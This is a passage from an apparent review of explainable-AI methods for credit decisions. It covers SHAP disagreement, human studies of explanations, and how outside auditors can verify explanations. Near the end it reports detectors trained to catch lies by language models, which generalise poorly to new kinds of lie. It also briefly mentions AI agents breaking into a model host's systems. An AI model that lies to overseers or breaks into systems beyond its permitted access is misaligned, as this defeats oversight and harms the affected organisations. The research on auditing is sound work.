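*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) also compared different models' explanations of the same decision, using 24 datasets. For each dataset, the study trained four kinds of model built from decision trees, plus logistic regression, and kept only the test cases on which all five models made the same decision. This left 93,510 comparisons between pairs of SHAP explanations. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them, and about three quarters of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

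All five models rated one defendant as high-risk, for example, but their explanations differed. XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions, followed by age, and logistic regression reversed that order. The differences were more serious for predictions of income from census data. The features with the most weight were marital status, relationship and occupation in XGBoost, and education, sex and age in logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have had a reason to investigate only the logistic regression model.

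Thackshanaramana concludes that the disagreement comes from the type of model rather than chance in training. Thackshanaramana tested this by training pairs of XGBoost models on the same data with different random seeds, and their explanations matched perfectly. But XGBoost doesn't sample at random under its default settings, so the two models in each pair were probably identical. Chance does matter for neural networks, because 34.4% of comparisons between two neural networks also fell below 0.5. The models were also only roughly equal in accuracy, averaging 79% for logistic regression and 82 to 83% for the others.

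In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than redrawing SHAP's background sample did when the dataset was small, and less when it was large. A bank with few past loans may therefore gain little from running SHAP more carefully if retraining the model next year will change the explanations anyway.

Unlike disagreement between reruns, disagreement between explanations of different models isn't a fault in the explanations. The applicant wants to know why the lender's model refused the loan, and other models don't change the answer. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should reveal such differences to help people decide which model to deploy. For instance, a validator could prefer a model that relies on payment history over an equally accurate one that relies on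 marital status.

The lender can't claim that the data show its model's reasons to be the true ones. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that incompatible models can fit both the data and expert knowledge equally well. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) notes that a model that performs nearly as well might explain a refusal differently, or even approve the loan.

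### Averaging and reporting uncertainty

Averaging repeated runs of one method on one model works well for reducing sampling noise, since quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the random error. The main obstacle is computing time. A single run over 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Averaging different methods is much harder to justify, because the mean of a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value doesn't measure what either method is designed to measure.

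Whether an averaged explanation is accurate depends on how the lender makes its decisions. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* combines several models to make explanations more consistent, which it presents as a partial solution. In the earlier example, one model uses only debt and the other uses only missed payments. For an applicant with both factors, each model's SHAP report gives 1/2 to the factor it uses, so the average report gives 1/4 to each. That average misdescribes both models, but if the lender decides by averaging the two models' scores, it is exactly the SHAP report for the combined model. A lender that averages its explanations should therefore also decide by averaging the models' scores.

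A lender can also report the uncertainty instead of trying to remove it. Patel recommends that anyone claiming that a change affected an explanation report how much the explanation varies when only the seed changes. For disagreement between models, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation between the explanations from several models that made the same decision. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, but when the score was below 0.5, it agreed only 34% of the time. Thackshanaramana suggests sending low-scoring cases to a human reviewer.

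Hwang and colleagues propose publishing ranges like those in the table above. The applicant could then have seen that no three features were reliably the main reasons for the high-risk rating. But a narrow range can still be misleading. Five runs with a K-means background would probably have produced a narrow range, but the top three features might have changed if the bank had used all of its data instead.

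## Whether explanations improve people's judgement

Researchers can measure faithfulness and disagreement without anybody reading an explanation, but finding out whether explanations help people takes studies with people. These studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Take a loan officer who sees a model's recommendation to refuse an applicant, along with an explanation:

- The officer may like the explanation, or feel more confident because of it.
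- The officer may be able to predict what the model would recommend for other applicants.
- The officer may rely on the model appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.
- The officer may make better decisions overall.

None of these guarantees any of the others. For example, an officer who gets 70% of cases right alone would get 90% right by copying a model that is right 90% of the time, but would catch none of the model's mistakes.

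### Predicting the model

Most interpretability scores for whole models involve no test of whether anyone can follow the model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested one score in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Their score is the number of operations (comparisons, look-ups and sums) that a computer performs to run the model on one case. Each split in a decision tree takes three operations and the endpoint takes two, so a case that passes five splits takes 17 operations and a case that passes ten takes 32. Unlike a count of nodes, this score can differ between two applicants to the same lender. If a tree for model $f$ checks high debt first, it takes 8 operations for the applicant with both risk factors and 5 for anyone without high debt.

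Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and showed each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, all trained on invented data with meaningless feature names. Participants worked out the model's yes/no output for one case, then said what it would be for a slightly changed case. Guessing would get half the answers right on each task. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a basic arithmetic check and said they had fully tried:

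| Model | First case right | Changed case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

This supports the common view that decision trees are the easiest of the three to follow, but more than a third of participants still got at least one answer wrong when using a tree. The support for the operation count is weaker. People took longer on models with more operations, but accuracy clearly fell as the count rose only among the decision trees. The tree was presented as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets full of multiplications, so part of the gap between model types probably reflects how well people do arithmetic.

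Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. By their count, a credit model that adds up 400 trees of depth 3 needs at least 4,400 operations, which is too many to check by hand in practice.

Speed matters as well as accuracy, and Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combine the two in one score:

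$$\text{ITR}=\frac{I(\text{people's answers};\ \text{model's answers})}{t}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that one set of answers provides about the other, and $t$ is the average response time. A good explanation should help people reproduce the model's answers quickly. Schmidt and Biessmann had crowd workers label film reviews as positive or negative, and sort books into nine categories, without seeing the model's predictions. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw three highlighted words, chosen either by LIME or by COVAR, a simpler method that picks words that tend to occur with a given prediction.

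To measure productivity, the researchers replaced the model's answers in the formula with the correct ones. With COVAR's highlights, the measured rate rose by 113% for film reviews, from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second, and by 19% for books. They base their claim that explanations can more than double "audit productivity" on the first figure. For film reviews, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.5% and the time per review fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. Measuring in bits makes the gain in accuracy look bigger, because a yes/no answer that is right 78% of the time carries about 0.24 bits and one that is right 84.5% of the time carries about 0.38.

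The word "audit" is misleading here because the workers were labelling texts, not examining a model. The model was right on about 87% of film reviews, so a company that wanted accurate labels would have done better to use the model's labels. No group saw the prediction without the highlights, so the highlights may have helped simply by revealing the model's answer.

Schmidt and Biessmann's second score suggests that people did over-rely on the model to some extent. It divides the information that people's answers carry about the model's predictions by the information they carry about the truth, so a value above 1 indicates that people are accepting the model's wrong predictions. For film reviews, the score was 0.71 with plain text, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR, whose highlights also raised productivity the most.

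### Catching the model's mistakes

Rudin expects people who can read a model to notice its flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw a black box. Apart from one deliberately odd case, everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed.

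People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though everyone would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied their model.

To test whether people notice errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price on their own before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment,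 except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. A lender could copy both remedies cheaply by asking loan officers to write down their own view first and by flagging unusual applications.

These results are evidence against showing weights to people who review one case after another, but they do little to weaken Rudin's broader argument. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they came up with the three-bathroom apartment by looking at their model's weights and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. They could predict where the model would fail before giving it such a case, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. A bank's validators also need to predict where a model will fail, and they have more time to do it than the study's participants, who were paid $2.50.

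Professionals can also miss many problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine an income model. Five used SHAP, and the other six had a generalized additive model with a plot of each feature's curve. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six common problems the task covered, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

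The researchers created one of the problems by changing the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as poorly written software might do with missing values. The plots then showed a strange spike at 38. Four of the eleven participants noticed something wrong. Another said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". The researchers had planted four faults in the data, so the eleven participants could have caught 44 in total, but they caught 11. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

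The study had no group working without tools, so it can't show whether SHAP made the participants better or worse at finding faults. It does suggest that a bank shouldn't treat its data scientists' review of SHAP plots as evidence that the data are clean.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some of them saw plots with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than other participants did, but they rated it about equally ready to deploy. Few people in any group expressed doubts about the model or the data. Participants with the additive model read their plots more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP.

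### Trusting a model because of its explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to make people trust a bad model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which law students had told them it should never use. It ignored previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, which the students did want it to use. They then wrote three explanations of the whole model as if-then rules, each of which matched the model's decisions on 97 to 99% of test cases. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

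| What the students saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted features, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to be due to chance. The misleading explanations matched the model so well because they used features correlated with race and gender.

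Even a more attentive student could not have found the problem from the two misleading explanations, and a validator who measured surrogate fit would have seen 97% or 98%. So a reviewer's trust is poor evidence about a model when the model's owner has chosen the explanation. The students' written reasons also suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender in the rules, which tests the explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

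### Making better decisions

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, a study has to compare people who see the model's prediction and an explanation with people who see the prediction alone. Some prominent studies lack the second group. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than without either, so the improvement could have come entirely from the model.

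#### Fraud analysts

Two experiments compared showing people a model's score and an explanation with showing them the score alone. Both used the same three professional fraud analysts, who review orders for an online retailer when its model is unsure. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts were right on 62% of orders when they saw only the order data. When they also saw the model's risk score, their accuracy fell to 51%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since the researchers had picked a sample that was half fraudulent. Adding an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for tree models) raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant.

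Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the real job. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, and raised the sample to 500 orders per condition. They also added two fake explanations, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

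Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With their settings, blocking a legitimate $100 order costs $80, mostly because the customer may take the purchase elsewhere, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Accuracy would be a bad guide here because approving every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would lose about 13% of revenue if all orders were the same size.

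| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

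The score made the analysts much faster. The real explanations slowed them down again and did not significantly change the revenue lost, and the fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts liked the real ones. They said they were sure of their decision on 24% of orders with the score alone and on 36% with LIME. Losses were highest with LIME, though the difference was not significant. The analysts gave the fake explanations low ratings, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

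The sample was only three people, and all of them went through the conditions in the same order, so the effects of practice and of explanations are hard to separate. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have got better at ignoring explanations by the time they saw the fake ones. The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether the model's score helps or hurts accuracy, but neither showed a significant improvement from adding an explanation to the score.

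#### Doctors

Medicine has far more evidence, and the results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians or other health professionals. Thirteen of them tested whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

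Some of the variation seems to depend on whether the advice was right. In two studies explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice, but in three they did more damage when the advice was wrong, because clinicians found the wrong advice more convincing. The average effect of an explanation may therefore depend on how often the model makes mistakes, which experimenters often control. In 12 of the 45 studies the researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a real model.

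*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports a more typical result. In one of the better studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels behind the prediction, but that further increase was not statistically significant. In another study, 118 people without medical training preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and reported more trust and better understanding, though laypeople's preferences are a weak reason for a hospital to choose an explanation method.

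The most favourable recent trial tested a language model's written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and had each radiologist diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked without help. The others got advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

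In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised doctors' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help and by 7.2 points over seeing only its diagnosis. The other two forms of advice did not improve accuracy significantly over no help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures give only partial support to this. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare ones. So the radiologists who saw reasoning also got slightly better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94% with reasoning and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and the effect of reasoning was no longer significant. (A regression on all the cases that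 adjusted for whether the advice was right still favoured reasoning, so the question is open.)

There is also little sign that explanations help people catch errors. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 25 to 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis. The list of five was longer and looked more clinical, which made radiologists less critical. They accepted its top suggestion in 63 to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

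Even if the benefit is real, it may not extend to lending. A radiologist can check a stated reason against the scan, so the reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A refused applicant who reads "your debt is too high" has nothing similar to check the reason against, so the applicant needs it to be faithful to the model.

### Who the evidence is about

Evidence for the four outcomes comes from different groups of people. The best evidence that people can predict a model comes from studies of online workers using very small models. Explanations made fraud analysts feel surer of their decisions, but in Jackson and colleagues' review they raised trust and similar attitudes among clinicians in only four of ten studies. Evidence of better decisions comes mainly from some of the clinical studies. The clearest improvements in appropriate reliance came from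 measures other than explanations, namely the warning and perhaps asking people to judge first.

Inferring one outcome from another is risky. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's success at predicting a model's output nor their opinion of its explanations indicated how well they would do on the real task. Only 5 of the 45 studies in the clinical review measured attitudes, actions and performance together, and only 2 took place in real clinical settings. Evidence can be even scarcer for new medical devices. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, another 2026 review, covers 20 studies of AI for bedside and portable scanners. Only two of them gave clinicians any explanation, and neither tested whether the clinicians understood it or decided differently because of it.

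None of the experiments described here tested auditors, regulators, loan officers or benefits officials. The three fraud analysts are the closest to a bank's reviewers, and Kaur and colleagues' data scientists are the closest to its validators. Schmidt and Biessmann use the word "auditor", but only for crowd workers.

These results may not show whether explanations help auditors, whose job is different. Auditors look for patterns of faults across many cases, and they may have weeks to work and some ability to run the model themselves. Researchers could test the effect on auditors directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would give professional auditors several credit models, some with planted faults, and let all of them submit test cases, but provide explanations to only half. Comparing the number of faults each group found and false alarms it raised would measure what explanations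 add to an audit.

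## Whether an outside auditor can verify explanations

Most of the studies described so far assume that whoever produces an explanation wants it to be accurate. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call this a cooperative setting and give examples such as developers debugging their own model. When a bank refuses a loan, however, the applicant may use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer an explanation that nobody can contest, whether or not it reflects how the model works. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in such adversarial settings.

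Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so a bank can choose among several defensible explanations without lying. The bank chooses the explanation method, the settings and the reference data, and often the model too. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant under a common black-box model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. Other researchers have shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations look harmless.

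People can learn to trust a human expert by testing many explanations over time, but a refused loan applicant usually gets only one letter explaining the bank's decision. A consumer group could collect thousands of these letters and check whether the explanations fit the bank's decisions.

### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much data this check needs. Their auditor gets only a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. They treat an explanation of the case $x$ as a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who satisfies the conditions, and the rule gives them all the same decision. For LIME, the region is a neighbourhood of $x$ and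 the rule is linear.

The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region that the rule gets wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$ for an unacceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose explanations reach it:

$$L_\gamma=\Pr_x\bigl[L(x)\ge\gamma\bigr].$$

Locality, written $\lambda$, is the share of all cases that the smallest region covers.

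The lender's model $f$ refuses only applicants with both high debt and a missed payment. Suppose the lender gives every refused applicant the anchor "high debt" and gives accepted applicants anchors that are always right, such as "no missed payment". The lender accepts half of the applicants with high debt, so each refused applicant's explanation has a local loss of 1/2. A quarter of applicants get this explanation, so with $\gamma=0.1$ the explainability loss is 1/4. Each region covers half of all applicants, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. Among 40 sampled applicants, the auditor would expect about 20 with high debt, 10 of them accepted, which would make the fault obvious.

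The check gets harder as regions shrink because the auditor can test an explanation only on other sampled cases that fall inside its region. A sample of $n$ cases puts an average of $n\lambda$ in the smallest one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can succeed with a sample of about

$$N=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}\right),$$

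where $\varepsilon_2$ is the error the auditor tolerates in the explainability loss, $\varepsilon_1$ is the relative error it tolerates in the threshold, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The second term is roughly the number of cases needed inside a region, $1/(\gamma\varepsilon_1)^2$, divided by the region's share of the population. With $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_1$ at 0.1 and $\varepsilon_2$ at 0.01, the formula gives about 30,000 cases when $\lambda$ is 1/2 and about 10 million when $\lambda$ is 1/1,000, ignoring constants and the hidden factors. Gross errors like the one above show up much sooner.

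They also prove that no auditor can do much better in general. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if the sample has no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)\;\lambda^{\,1-c_1\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)}}$$

cases, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When the tolerances are small, this grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so halving the smallest region nearly doubles the data needed. An auditor might hope to compensate for thin data in each region by pooling many regions. The proof rules this out by constructing models for which a few cases per region carry no information at all.

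The lower bound holds even for explanations as simple as anchors, but its proof assumes that $\lambda$ is below $\varepsilon_2^2$ and that $\varepsilon_2$ is below 1/48. The bound therefore applies only to sets in which some explanation covers fewer than about one case in 2,300.

### How small the regions can get

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an example to show that explanations can be this narrow. The cases lie on three concentric spheres in a space with one dimension for each of the $d$ features. The spheres have almost the same radius, and each holds a third of the cases. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. An explanation of a case on the outer sphere consists of a ball around that case and a flat boundary between the two decisions.

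In a tiny ball, the spheres look like flat layers, and a flat boundary can run between them. In a larger ball, they curve too much for a flat boundary to separate layers so close together. The boundary misclassifies at least a third of the cases on matching patches of two neighbouring spheres, and these patches contain at least half of the cases in the ball. So by the theorem, with $d \geq 5$ features, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all cases. With 20 features, as in the German credit data, $3^{-19}$ is about one in 1.2 billion, so the auditor would need a sample of about 1.2 billion cases to expect even one more inside such a small ball.

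But one step in the published proof is wrong. It assumes that a cap reaching 60 degrees from its centre holds at most $3^{1-d}$ of a sphere. For $d=5$ that would be 1.2%, but the cap holds about 16%. Without this step, the argument for 20 features covers only balls that hold more than about 1% of cases, and an auditor needs only about 100 cases to expect another in a region that size. The stated bound is probably still true, because the spheres are close enough that a flat boundary fails even in much smaller balls, but it needs a different proof.

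Data on loan applicants isn't distributed on a sphere, so the example shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect extremely small regions for images, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph could hardly be used to classify any other. They think anchors can be audited on tables with few features. The average lending anchor that Ribeiro and colleagues tested was broad enough to check, but locality depends on the narrowest anchor, and anchors near the decision boundary can be very narrow. An auditor could still check the broad anchors and list the rest as unverified.

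*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this partial approach. Its theory applies directly to auditing anchors and gives upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed, which match up to logarithmic factors. The paper measures the auditor's average error over all cases. The amount of data needed depends on how many cases can lie outside one another's regions, not on the size of the smallest region. The audit therefore needs much more data when there are many small, separate regions, but not when there are only a few very narrow anchors. This agrees with the earlier negative result for data with many features.

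SHAP falls outside the framework because a list of Shapley values comes with neither a region nor a rule. The auditor can check that the values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, but a false report can also pass this check. For the refused applicant under model $f$, the correct report gives each factor 3/8, and a false report that gives high debt 3/4 and the missed payment 0 has the same total. A letter that lists a bank's "main reasons" is even harder to test because it usually has no numbers.

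Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that passing a check is "necessary but not sufficient" for trusting the provider. For example, Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of the bail model would have passed easily.

### What unrestricted queries add

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only solution is to give auditors more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four levels of access. Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and read outputs, gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access includes all its parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code and documentation.

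With black-box access to any input, an auditor can invent cases inside the region an explanation covers instead of waiting for real ones to fall there. About 1,100 invented cases are enough to estimate a local loss to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether the region covers half of all applicants or one in a billion. The estimate applies to real applicants only if the invented cases resemble them. Some explanations take far fewer queries to check. One query settles whether an income of £45,000 would have been enough for the loan, though confirming that no smaller change would have worked takes many more.

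Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are redundant for an auditor who can query the model, because the auditor should test it directly for discrimination or other faults. That is good advice for auditing the model, but the bank also sends explanations to customers who act on them, so somebody should check whether they are true. Honest explanations may also save the auditor work. *XAudit* (2022) reports that explanations significantly reduced the number of queries an audit needed in its experiments, although in theory the saving varied widely between explanation methods. The paper leaves auditing with incorrect explanations to future work, but that case matters most when the auditor distrusts the bank.

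Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can find without any explanation from the model's owner. They trained eight models to predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 clinical variables. They then made 24 copies and planted a flaw in each: a predicted risk that was too low for one group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an arbitrary jump in risk at a cut-off. The auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, could submit any invented patients and see the predictions. It audited every model three times without knowing which ones had flaws.

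GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and listed it first in 68 of them. A run typically took 16 minutes. All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. A supervisor would have to verify each reported problem, which requires only more queries.

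The result is encouraging for audits that work by querying a model, but the flaws were large and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A short program written by people who knew the three kinds found all 24 flaws. It is still unknown how well either approach would find a kind of flaw that was not named in advance.

### Parameters and training data

Access to a model's weights may help an auditor less than people expect. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra examine neural networks with up to 38,401 weights, trained on simulated patients. When it could run calculations, GPT-6 Astra did as well with the networks' predictions alone as with their weights. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one.

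Access to a model's internals is more useful when the auditor doubts that the reported answers are genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained automated auditors on about 1,000 small classifiers to judge whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query. Auditors that saw only decisions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score and internal values raised the AUC for spotting false answers from 0.50 to about 0.7 on average, which still leaves many mistakes. An auditor of a bank would also lack 1,000 similar models with known answers to learn from.

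Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by language models. With full access to the models and the most data, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. More access sometimes made them worse on new kinds, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the training examples. Reading a model's internals is therefore not yet a dependable way for an auditor to tell whether its stated reasons are honest.

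Bressan and colleagues prove that even an auditor who knows a model exactly can be unable to estimate, from any fixed amount of data, how often an anchor is right. That frequency also depends on which kinds of applicant are common, which the auditor can't learn from the model's parameters.

One of Liu and Yang's simulated networks predicted too low a risk for women farmers over 65 because its training records missed many deaths among them. GPT-6 Astra noticed the odd subgroup in all six runs. But an unusually low prediction could also be correct, and an auditor would need the training records, or better ones, to tell whether it was.

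Bordt and colleagues consider an auditor who has full access, including to the source code. This auditor can confirm that the bank implemented its explanation method properly, retrain the model with other settings and produce alternative explanations. However, if the bank's settings are reasonable and its model is accurate, the auditor has no standard for calling the bank's explanation wrong and an alternative right.

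According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers of the largest AI systems decide what access outside auditors get, and often allow only queries. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

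### Guarantees and cryptographic proofs

A lender may be willing to prove something about its explanations even if it won't reveal its model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system for doing this with LIME:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them.
2. The applicant submits an application along with a random number. The bank combines this with a random number that it fixed in advance, and uses the result to draw LIME's perturbed cases.
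3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof establishes that the committed model and the stated LIME procedure produced the explanation, and discloses nothing else about the weights.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The system burdens customers much less than collecting thousands of letters would. Because both sides contribute to the random number, the bank can't rerun LIME until it gets reasons it likes.

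The proof covers the calculation but not the choice of settings, so the bank could still pick the kernel width that produces the coefficients it prefers. Günther and colleagues showed that a correctly computed explanation can also give no information about any other case.

Researchers have developed similar proofs for training. With the method in *ZKBoost* (2026), a bank can prove that it trained an XGBoost model on a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the model or the data. This would stop a bank from showing the auditor one dataset and using another, but the secret data may still be full of errors. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) presents a way for an outsider to check explanations that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. The outsider has to retrain the model repeatedly, which could be expensive for a large model, although the number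 of retrainings doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

Another option is an explanation with a mathematical guarantee of its accuracy, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see as a complement to their own work. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) provides such a guarantee for linear explanations, but on US census data it would require about $10^{11}$ samples for a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence. In practice, about 1,000 samples were enough. A lender that used 1,000 would probably have a good explanation but couldn't use the guarantee to prove it.

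The same paper found that its explanations generally became more accurate as they became more local. This makes auditing from samples harder, because a lender that narrows its explanations to make them more accurate also leaves outsiders with fewer cases to check them on.

### Testing outcomes directly

An auditor who suspects discrimination can ignore explanations and count decisions. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, which Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, define for two groups as

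$$d=\Pr[\text{accept}\mid\text{group 1}]-\Pr[\text{accept}\mid\text{group 0}].$$

Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the lender accepts 60% of one and 50% of the other. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14. This calculation doesn't depend on how many features the model has or whether it is a short list of rules or a neural network. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals reduced the error in estimating this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest automated auditors.

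When a provider knows about an audit, the audit depends on the provider answering honestly. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides from the provider which of the submitted cases the auditor will use.

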